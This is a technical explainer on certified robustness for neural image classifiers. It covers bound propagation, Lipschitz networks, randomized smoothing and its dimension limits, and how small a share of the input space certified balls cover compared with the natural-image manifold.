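# What local robustness certificates guarantee about image classifiers, and how little of the input space they cover

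## What a local robustness certificate says

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A local robustness certificate is a proof that a particular classifier gives the same label to every picture within a stated small distance of one particular picture. Most work on certificates concerns neural networks, which learn to classify from labelled examples, because a trained network often changes its label after an alteration too slight for a person to see.

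### Pictures as points

An image classifier's input might be a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a brightness level from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them all between 0 and 1. The photograph is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The set of all possible pictures of that size is the input cube, written [0,1]³⁰⁷².

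Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Others apply an activation function, such as the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an image x from CIFAR-10, the last layer produces ten scores, F₁(x) to F₁₀(x), and the classifier's label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The constants no longer change after training, so the network is a fixed mathematical function that we can prove theorems about.

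Such theorems need a measure of distance between pictures, and two are in common use. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 values. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening a whole picture by two levels out of 255 moves it an L-infinity distance of 2/255, or about 0.008, but an L2 distance of 0.43, because thousands of tiny changes add up. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 moves the picture a distance of 1 on either measure. A norm is a mathematical measure of length, and a norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, called the radius, of a given input. An L2 ball is round, while an L-infinity ball is a cube.

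### Why researchers wanted proofs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, traces the systematic study of such inputs to independent work by Battista Biggio and colleagues and by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and 2014. In the tutorial's example, a standard network called ResNet-56 scores the top class for a CIFAR-10 picture 10.2 above its nearest rival, and a change with an L2 size of about 0.07 erases that lead. Spread evenly over the picture, this change would alter each colour value by about a third of one brightness level. Random noise of that size would rarely change the classification, so an attacker has to search for the right direction, but the search takes little compute.

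The first defences were empirical. Adversarial training, the best known, attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that followed, in which each defence held until somebody devised a better attack. Testing cannot break the cycle, because there are too many pictures to test. If each of the 3,072 values may move by up to two levels either way, each has five possible settings, and the number of nearby pictures is 5³⁰⁷², which has 2,148 digits. A failed attack leaves practically all of these pictures untried, whereas a proof has to cover all of them.

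### The property and the proof

The property to prove is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at a picture x, with radius ε, if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

The formula means that the classifier gives every picture x′ within distance ε of x the same label as x. The double bars denote the distance in use, either L2 or L-infinity. The condition does not involve the true label of x, and it applies only to pictures near x, whereas global robustness would put a condition on a whole input domain.

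A certificate is a proof that the formula holds at a given input. For one of the methods below, it is instead a statement that the formula holds, with a stated small chance of being wrong. The ball is called the certified ball, and its radius the certified radius. Some methods check a given radius and return "robust" or "unknown", while others return the largest radius they can prove for the image.

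A network may still be robust on a picture for which the verifier returns "unknown". In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against a strong set of attacks that could change every value by up to 2/255. The network still labelled 73.26% of the test pictures correctly, but a verifier with up to ten minutes for each picture could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Attacks give only an upper limit on the share of pictures on which the network is robust, and proofs give only a lower one, so the exact share is not known.

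### Bound propagation and complete search

The most direct way to get a certificate is to compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole ball. Interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation, replaces each input value with an interval from ε below it to ε above it, then computes the resulting intervals at each layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the arithmetic. A layer of multiplications and additions treats the centres of the intervals as an ordinary input, but multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights, so that errors add up and never cancel. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval separately. If the final lower bound on the top class's lead over every other class is above zero, every image in the ball gets the same label.

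A toy network with two inputs illustrates the interval method and its weakness. Let the inputs be 0.6 and 0.4, with ε = 0.1, so that the intervals are [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. One hidden unit computes the difference of the inputs, which lies in [0, 0.4], and another computes their sum, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The ReLU changes neither. Suppose the lead of the top class is the sum, minus twice the difference, minus 0.05. At the original input the lead is 0.55. The interval method combines the smallest sum with the largest difference and gets 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.05 = −0.05, which is below zero, so there is no certificate. Yet the true minimum over the box is 0.15. The interval bound is too low because the method bounds the sum and the difference separately, even though the smallest sum requires a first input of 0.5 and the largest difference requires 0.7.

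Complete search makes up for this loss by splitting the problem into parts. If we split the first input's interval at 0.6 and run the same arithmetic on each half, the lower bounds become 0.15 and 0.05, both above zero, which proves robustness. Practical verifiers use this scheme, called "branch and bound", with tighter bounds than plain intervals, and they usually split on whether a given ReLU is on or off instead of on the inputs. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a picture that violates it. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in the worst case these verifiers' running time grows exponentially with network size. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per picture, and checking the CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method at radius 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds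 reduced that to 208 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged.

Since these verifiers fail on ordinary networks, researchers train networks that are easier to verify. Certified training includes the propagated bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns to keep its bounds tight. Although plain intervals give the loosest bounds, they work best for this purpose. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise. Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. At radius 2/255, De Palma's certifiable network labels 81.55% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, against 88.23% for its adversarially trained teacher network.

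### Lipschitz bounds

A second method asks how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input a distance d never moves the output by more than L times d. Suppose that the network's list of scores has constant L in L2 distance, and that the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by equal amounts, which closes it by √2 times the distance the score list moves. The label therefore cannot change within a radius of

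R = M / (√2 · L).

If "cat" scores 1.5, "dog" scores 1.1 and every other class scores lower, the margin is 0.4. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.4 / 1.414, or about 0.28. If the best known upper bound on L is 10, the certified radius for the same scores is only 0.028.

Even with a large margin, a useful certificate requires a provably small L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. If each of ten layers could double a distance, the bound is 1,024, even if no input ever meets the worst case in all ten. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers have constant 1 by design, typically from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. The certificate then takes no more computation than running the classifier once. In the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, a network of this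 kind has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the picture where ResNet-56 lost its large lead within 0.07.

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers work with rounded ones, so the proof gives less assurance about any given program than about the formula. Brau and colleagues report that a team under J. Tobler found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known Lipschitz method. The code certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Such errors can come from a routine that estimates L from below, because an L that is too small makes the radius too large.

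### Randomized smoothing

The third method works with any classifier and needs no access to the inside of the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier, not the network underneath. Moving the picture slightly moves the distribution of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, which limits how much the share of copies given each label can change.

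Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Cullen and colleagues give the certified L2 radius as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.975 becomes 1.96). The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A, and putting that in gives the simpler form R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

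*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, 10,000 more to estimate its share, and a permitted error rate of 0.001. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 copies are classified as "cat". The observed share is 0.99, but the true share could be lower, and the lower bound at that error rate is about 0.9865. This corresponds to 2.21 standard deviations, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. If all 10,000 copies agreed, the lower bound would be 0.9993 and the radius 0.80, the largest these settings can certify. If the lower bound falls below one half, the smoothed classifier abstains.

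The error rate means that, for any one picture, the sampling has at most one chance in a thousand of overstating the winner's share and so yielding a certificate that may be false. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even that too high for security-critical uses. They also point out that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network for each picture, which has kept most published tests to 1,000 pictures or fewer. They build Lipschitz networks, so they have a stake in the comparison, but both drawbacks are real. Smoothing does work with almost any network, including kinds with no known useful Lipschitz bound. The two approaches are also closely related, because the smoothed vote share, once converted by Φ⁻¹, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ whatever the underlying network. The radius formula follows from that.

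### Certified accuracy and current scores

To compare methods, researchers choose a radius ε and measure certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. Only the first condition depends on the true label. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten pictures correctly and has certificates at radius ε for five of those eight and for one of the two it gets wrong. Six pictures have certificates, but the certified accuracy is 50% because one of the six is mislabeled. Papers on bound propagation often combine the two conditions by replacing f(x) with the true label in the robustness formula. This requires knowing the true label, so it works on a test set but not on new pictures after deployment.

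LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in January 2026, has the highest recent scores for L2 distance among Lipschitz networks. Earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at a fairly modest size. LipNeXt was designed to scale further, and it reaches two billion parameters by updating its orthogonal matrices directly during training. On ImageNet, a much harder photo dataset with 1,000 classes, separate models trained for each radius reach 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 73.2% at radius 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. A larger version, trained on additional pictures from an image generator, reaches 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the same three radii.

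No later Lipschitz network appears to have exceeded the ImageNet figures. The margin over earlier work varies with the radius. At radius 1, the previous Lipschitz result in their comparison was 14.2%, but at 36/255 a network with 86 million parameters, trained with the help of generated images, had already reached 40.7%. The ImageNet comparison also leaves out smoothed classifiers, which score far higher. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2022) reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, more than three times 36/255, though certificates from smoothing have a small chance of being wrong.

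For L-infinity distance, the best results on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 are nearly equal, with 64.60% from De Palma in February 2026 and 64.54% from Kaulen and colleagues in June. At 8/255, an older design called SortNet leads De Palma's table with 40.39%, while ReLU networks reach about 35.5%. Kaulen's team found that interval-based training has stopped improving at this larger radius, and that the original interval method, when properly tuned, still performs about as well as its successors.

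| Pictures | Distance and radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training pictures | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
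| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 (SortNet) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | De Palma |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | L-infinity, 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

The L2 and L-infinity rows measure different things. An L2 ball of radius 36/255 includes a picture with one value changed by 36 brightness levels, which an L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 excludes. The L-infinity ball includes the picture with every value two levels brighter, which is outside the L2 ball because its L2 distance is 0.43, three times that ball's radius.

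The L-infinity scores are probably also somewhat too high. Researchers in certified training commonly choose a method's settings using the test images, and both De Palma and Kaulen's team did so to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When Kaulen's team instead chose the settings using images held back from the training set, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method they tried.

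## How much of the input space certified balls fill

Certified accuracy is a share of test images and doesn't measure how much of the input cube the certified balls fill. We can calculate that fraction from the radius and the number of dimensions, without knowing anything about the network. For colour photographs, it is so close to zero that only its order of magnitude is useful.

### L-infinity balls

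An L-infinity ball of radius ε is a small cube with sides of length 2ε. Since the input cube has a volume of 1, the ball's volume is also its share of the input cube, and for d values

share ≤ (2ε)ᵈ.

The share can be smaller than (2ε)ᵈ because part of the ball may lie outside the input cube. For instance, an input value of 0 can only go up, which halves the ball's width along that coordinate.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 2ε is 0.0627, whose base-10 logarithm is −1.2024. Multiplying by the 3,072 input dimensions gives −3,693.8, so one ball fills at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the input cube. If all 10,000 test pictures had certificates and no two balls overlapped, the total would be about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰. The best network in De Palma's comparison is correct and certified on about 40% of the test pictures at this radius, which lowers the exponent by 0.4. Ten trillion certified pictures would bring the total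 to about 10⁻³⁶⁸¹.

Certified balls fill so little of the input space because it has so many dimensions. The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have only five inputs. With five inputs, a box of the same width fills about a millionth of the cube, and 1,048,576 boxes, 16 along each side, cover it completely. A verifier could check every box and so prove something about the whole input domain. With 3,072 inputs, the same tiling would take 16³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, boxes.

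Increasing the radius adds little coverage until the ball is almost as wide as the cube. A ball of radius 0.25 around a uniformly mid-grey picture lets every value vary over half its range, but fills only 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the cube. To fill half the cube, the ball would have to let every value vary over 99.98% of its range.

### L2 balls

For the round L2 ball, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard volume formula:

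V = π^(d/2) · Rᵈ / Γ(d/2 + 1).

The gamma function, Γ, extends the factorial to fractions. When d is even, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2. For CIFAR-10, that is 1 × 2 × … × 1,536, or about 10⁴²²⁹·². The power of π in the numerator is about 10⁷⁶³·⁶, so a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵·⁶.

The volume of an L2 ball shrinks toward zero as d grows because the factorial grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power d. Going from d − 2 to d dimensions multiplies the volume by 2πR²/d. For R = 1, this factor is above one up to six dimensions, below one after that, and only 0.002 at 3,072 dimensions. For an L-infinity ball, the corresponding factor is (2ε)² in any number of dimensions. The L2 factor shrinks because an L2 radius limits the total squared change, which all the values have to share. An L2 change of 1 spread evenly over five values moves each by 0.45, while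 the same change spread over 3,072 values moves each by 0.018, or 4.6 brightness levels.

A ball of radius 0.5 around the centre of the unit cube touches every face. It fills 79% of the square in two dimensions and 52% of the cube in three, but only 0.25% in ten dimensions and about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies towards its corners, which for CIFAR-10 are 27.7 from the centre.

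| Ball around one CIFAR-10 picture | Volume, as a share of the input cube |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 2/255 | 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³ |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ |
| L2, radius 36/255 | 10⁻⁶⁰⁷⁸ |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ |
| L2, radius 1 | 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶ |
| L2, radius 10 | 10⁻³⁹⁴ |

These figures are upper limits because they include any part of a ball that lies outside the cube. To fill half the cube, an L2 ball centred on the mid-grey image needs a radius of 16. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so most of its images, from all ten classes, lie inside that ball. A certificate for the whole ball would require the classifier to give all of those images the same label. Better verifiers therefore cannot make L2 balls fill a noticeable share of the cube for a classifier that can tell the classes apart.

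### Counting pictures

Image files store brightness in whole levels, so we can count images instead of measuring volume. A CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each value (eight levels down, eight up, and no change), so it contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. That is at most about 10⁻³⁶¹⁸ of the total, which is more than the share by volume because 17/256 is slightly larger than 16/255.

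A computer that had classified 10¹⁸ images every second since the Big Bang would have classified fewer than 10³⁶. A single certificate therefore covers far more images than testing ever could, but it leaves almost all possible images uncovered.

The number of pictures in a certified ball grows exponentially with dimension, but the ball's share of the input space shrinks whenever ε is below 1/2, as it is for every certificate in use. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, correctly gives the volume as (2ε)ᵈ but mistakenly says that it grows exponentially with dimension. Nearly all of the uncovered pictures look like random static, which is the main reason to doubt that volume is the right measure.

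### Projected smoothing

Certified regions of other shapes can be much larger than balls. Pfrommer and colleagues found that ordinary randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 gave a median certified ball volume of 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ among correctly classified test images, which corresponds to an L2 radius of about 0.505. Their method, projected randomized smoothing, raised the median volume to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with the same image size, the median rose from 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ to at least 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸.

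The method begins with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in the input space along which the training pictures vary most. Each direction is a pattern that can be added to or subtracted from a picture. The leading patterns are broad areas of light and dark, and the last are mostly fine-grained. In CIFAR-10, the first 620 of the 3,072 patterns account for 99% of the variance. Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 patterns.

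To classify a picture, the method computes how much of each of the 450 patterns the picture contains, which reduces 3,072 numbers to 450. It then applies ordinary smoothing to these 450 numbers. For each noisy list, it rebuilds a slightly degraded picture and runs the network on it. The usual formula gives a certified radius R in this 450-dimensional space.

The last step is to translate the certificate back to the original picture. Let the 450 patterns be the columns of a matrix U, so that Uᵀδ lists how far a change δ moves each of the 450 numbers. The label stays the same for every change with

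‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

A change δ made up only of the 2,622 discarded patterns has Uᵀδ = 0. The projection removes it before the image reaches the network, so it can be as large as the input cube allows. The certified region is therefore a kind of cylinder, about as narrow as an ordinary certified ball in the 450 directions the method keeps and extending to the boundaries of the cube in all the others.

Suppose a picture has only two values, and the method keeps only the direction in which both rise together and certifies the picture (0.6, 0.4) with R = 0.1. Changing the picture to (0.9, 0.1) moves it an L2 distance of 0.42 but leaves the sum of the values the same, so the label cannot change. Raising both values by 0.1 moves the picture only 0.14, but the result is outside the certificate. The certified strip fills 26% of the square of possible pictures, whereas an ordinary ball of radius 0.1 would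 fill 3%.

Computing the exact volume of such a cylinder inside a cube of 3,072 dimensions is very hard, which is why Pfrommer's team reports a lower bound. It rests on a theorem that Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979: a flat slice of any dimension through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. With p for the number of patterns kept, the bound is

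V ≥ [π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · rᵖ · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(d−p).

Here t measures how far the slice through the picture is from the cube's centre, and r is any radius up to R that keeps the last bracket positive. The improvement comes from having 450 instead of 3,072 in the gamma function. The bound is probably very loose. It is largest when r is at most p/2d, or 0.073, but the certified radii are around 0.5, similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the bound leaves out most of the region.

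The extra volume is useful mainly if networks are vulnerable in the discarded directions. Pfrommer's team tested this by attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using only the patterns left over after those that account for the first 99% of the variance. When allowed to change each value by roughly four times as much as unrestricted attacks, these attacks succeeded about as often, and far more often than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognise the altered pictures. Projection therefore removes a real weakness, although exploiting that weakness takes larger changes.

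The method's drawback is that computing t took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on ImageNet it needed more memory than was available. Checking whether a particular change δ lies in the certified region is easy, because it only requires computing Uᵀδ.

### ANCER's ellipsoids

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, stretch the ball instead. Their method adds more noise to some values than to others, which turns the certified region into an ellipsoid that is longest along the values with the most noise. If σᵢ is the noise level for value i and r is the certified radius measured in units of the noise, the ellipsoid reaches a distance of rσᵢ along that value's axis. To compare ellipsoids with balls, the team uses a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume:

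R̃ = r · (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_d)^(1/d).

For an input with two values, noise levels of 0.1 and 0.4 with r = 2 give an ellipse that reaches 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, with a proxy radius of 0.4. For each picture, ANCER searches for the noise levels that give the largest proxy radius while keeping the shortest semi-axis at least as long as the radius of the best round ball, so that the ellipsoid contains that ball. On CIFAR-10 networks with standard smoothing training, the average proxy radius was 1.77, compared with 0.72 for fixed, round noise.

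Volume ratios make modest increases in proxy radius look enormous. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.77 has about 10¹¹⁹⁸ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.72, though its radius is only about 2.5 times as large. Similarly, the 1,202 orders of magnitude between ordinary and projected smoothing correspond to an increase in proxy radius from 0.505 to 1.24.

A more serious objection to ANCER's certificates comes from Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), who argue in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that tuning the noise for each picture invalidates the proof. The smoothing theorem compares the votes at two pictures under the same noise. If ANCER tunes the noise for picture x, the theorem guarantees the label of a nearby picture x′ under x's noise. But when x′ is the input, ANCER tunes the noise again, and the theorem doesn't cover the vote under the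 new noise.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in noise level matters, because noise vectors drawn at the same level have nearly the same length. On CIFAR-10, nearly all noise vectors have lengths within about 1 of 27.7 at σ = 0.5, and they cluster just as tightly around 24.9 at σ = 0.45. The two sets of noisy pictures barely overlap, even if x and x′ are the same picture, so a network could classify one set as "cat" and the other as "dog". Súkeník's team calculated how much the noise level may vary before certification becomes impossible. If the winning class gets 99.9% of the votes at a CIFAR-10 picture, no certificate can extend to a point whose noise level is less than 95.3% of that picture's. For ImageNet, the threshold is 99.4%.

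Eiras and colleagues deal with the problem by storing the regions their system has already certified and comparing each new region with them. In their reported results, the system abstains whenever two regions overlap. This restores consistency, but the answers now depend on the order in which the pictures arrive. They found so few overlaps that the order hardly affected their results, and they recommend the method for offline use, where speed is less important. Pfrommer and colleagues reply that if every input modifies the classifier, it is unclear which classifier the certificate covers. That seems right, because the certificate then applies to a classifier together with its history of inputs, which is a weaker and less convenient guarantee than one about a fixed function.

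In their comparison, Pfrommer et al. removed ANCER's memory and counted its volumes as if the noise tuned for each image applied across the whole input space. This favours ANCER, but its median certified volume on CIFAR-10 was 10⁻³⁸⁸¹, still 706 orders of magnitude smaller than projected smoothing's.

Súkeník and colleagues also showed how to vary the noise while keeping the certificates valid, by making it change very slowly from one point to the next. On CIFAR-10, this certified more images than constant noise at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5.

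### How dimension limits the smoothing radius

An L2 ball's volume could stay comparable to the cube's as the dimension d grows if its radius grew in proportion to √d. But ordinary smoothing gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which does not depend on d. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes (p_A = 0.99), the radius is 0.58 for an image of any size. The factorial in the denominator of the volume formula therefore outgrows the numerator, and the ball's volume shrinks toward zero as d increases.

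An L2 certificate of radius R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d for a picture with d values, because changing every value by ε moves the picture an L2 distance of ε√d. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.0105, or 2.7 brightness levels. ImageNet pictures typically have 150,528 values, so the same L2 radius guarantees only 0.0015, or 0.4 of a level. Two different stored pictures differ by at least one level in some value, so this L-infinity ball contains no stored picture except the original.

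*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that other kinds of noise do no better if they are drawn independently for each input value from one symmetric, continuous distribution. For a given noise variance and given vote shares, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify falls at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

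The proof uses the fact that a smoothing certificate depends only on the network's vote shares, so it must hold for every classifier with those shares. One such classifier adds up all the input values and compares the total with a threshold. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the noise in that total has standard deviation σ√d, or 13.9. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 raises the total by 96, which is seven standard deviations and enough to overturn almost any majority. Changing the noise distribution makes little difference, because the sum of thousands of independent terms follows a bell curve almost regardless of how each term is distributed.

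Using more noise on larger pictures might keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking. Neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution photograph carry much the same information, so averaging them cancels some of the noise. If a classifier could tolerate noise that grew with √d, the L-infinity radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. As resolution rose, the network's accuracy on noisy pictures improved enough to increase the certified radii. But high-resolution datasets usually pose harder problems. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level, the L2 radius barely grew, and the L-infinity radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

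Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a broader limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. No method that uses only the vote shares can certify an L2 radius that grows with the dimension d, or an L-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, even if the noise varies arbitrarily from one picture to another. The proof's only assumption about accuracy is that, for any two pictures at least a fixed distance apart, some underlying classifier produces noticeably different votes. Without such an assumption, one could certify everything by adding so much noise that every picture got the same label.

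Certified L2 radii need not shrink as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 result of Wu and colleagues that limits the L2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise vector. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows as σ√d, so the limit stays at about 5σ. The limit would shrink if the total length of the noise stayed fixed as d grew.

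The limits of Yang and colleagues apply to methods that use only the vote shares under a single noise distribution, and their paper suggests collecting more information about the network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* by taking a second vote with noise from a different distribution, which can be the first distribution without its longest noise vectors. If the network is always right on the shorter vectors, the second vote shows that its errors all lie far from the picture. This rules out many of the worst cases that the ordinary certificate has to allow for.

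Under that assumption, and for large enough d, they proved that the certified L2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d. They found that a well-trained ImageNet network may meet the condition for a significant portion of inputs. In their experiments with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, the method consistently certified larger radii than ordinary smoothing, but it took 200,000 to 800,000 copies for the radius to grow with dimension as the theorem predicts.

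At σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius would be 1.9 at ImageNet's input size but only 0.28 at CIFAR-10's, which is less than an ordinary certificate gives when the top class gets 99% of the votes. The radius grows with √d, which cancels the factorial in the volume formula and leaves about (0.083σ)ᵈ. The ball's share of the input cube therefore still falls by a constant factor with every added dimension, as it does for an L-infinity ball of fixed radius.

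## How much of the data lies near certified points

Certified balls fill almost none of the input cube, but nearly all of the rest is visual noise that no camera will ever produce. A classifier for photographs does not need to treat this noise consistently, so certificates do not need to cover it. Balls in the right places could still contain every photograph the classifier will receive, so the tiny share of the cube they fill is not, by itself, enough evidence that certificates miss anything important.

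A fairer measure of coverage would count only the images that matter. For security, these are the images close to natural ones, since an attacker who makes small changes can reach only those. For ordinary use, they are the new images a classifier will receive, and coverage is the probability that the next one falls inside an already certified ball.

### The surface of natural images

Suppose a photographer takes pictures of a sculpted head, moving the camera sideways or up and down and moving one lamp. A grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, but three numbers determine all of them. The possible pictures therefore form a curved three-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside a 4,096-dimensional cube. *3L-D* (2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the idea that natural images "concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold" whose dimension reflects the number of independent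 ways in which they vary.

Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of image data exactly. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on pictures of a head, and their estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7. For MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, seven methods give between 8 and 15 dimensions and the eighth gives 85. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes earlier estimates of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, while its own estimates for CIFAR-10's bird pictures range from about 16 to 34. Twenty is a reasonable but uncertain working figure for CIFAR-10.

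The surface may also be disconnected. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces, each with its own dimension.

The codimension of a surface of dimension k in a space of dimension d is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, there are 3,052 such directions, and small changes along them produce slightly unnatural pictures.

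### The tube around the surface

The tube of radius ε around a surface is the set of all points within distance ε of it. If the surface consists of all natural pictures, an attacker who can change any natural picture by up to ε can reach exactly the points in the tube, so a classifier must be correct throughout the tube to resist this attacker.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the tube a finite set of balls can fill. Let n be the number of balls, all of L2 radius ε and centred on the surface, and let A be the surface's k-dimensional area. Their Theorem 5 gives

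share of tube ≤ [π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · εᵏ · n / A.

The proof compares the total volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls together have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball, and less if they overlap. At each point of the surface, the tube extends a distance ε in every direction perpendicular to the surface, so its cross-section there is a ball of dimension d − k. The tube's volume is A times the volume of that cross-section, and dividing one total by the other gives the formula.

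A straight line is the simplest case. In the plane, its tube is a strip, and a row of touching discs that covers the line fills 79% of the strip. In three dimensions, a row of touching balls fills 67% of the tube. In 3,072 dimensions, the balls still cover the whole line but fill only 2.3% of its tube.

For surfaces of higher dimension the loss is far greater. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a flat k-dimensional sheet and place the centres on a regular grid with spacing 2ε/√k, which is just close enough for the balls to cover every point of the sheet. Putting that number of balls into the formula gives

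share of tube ≤ [π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · (√k/2)ᵏ.

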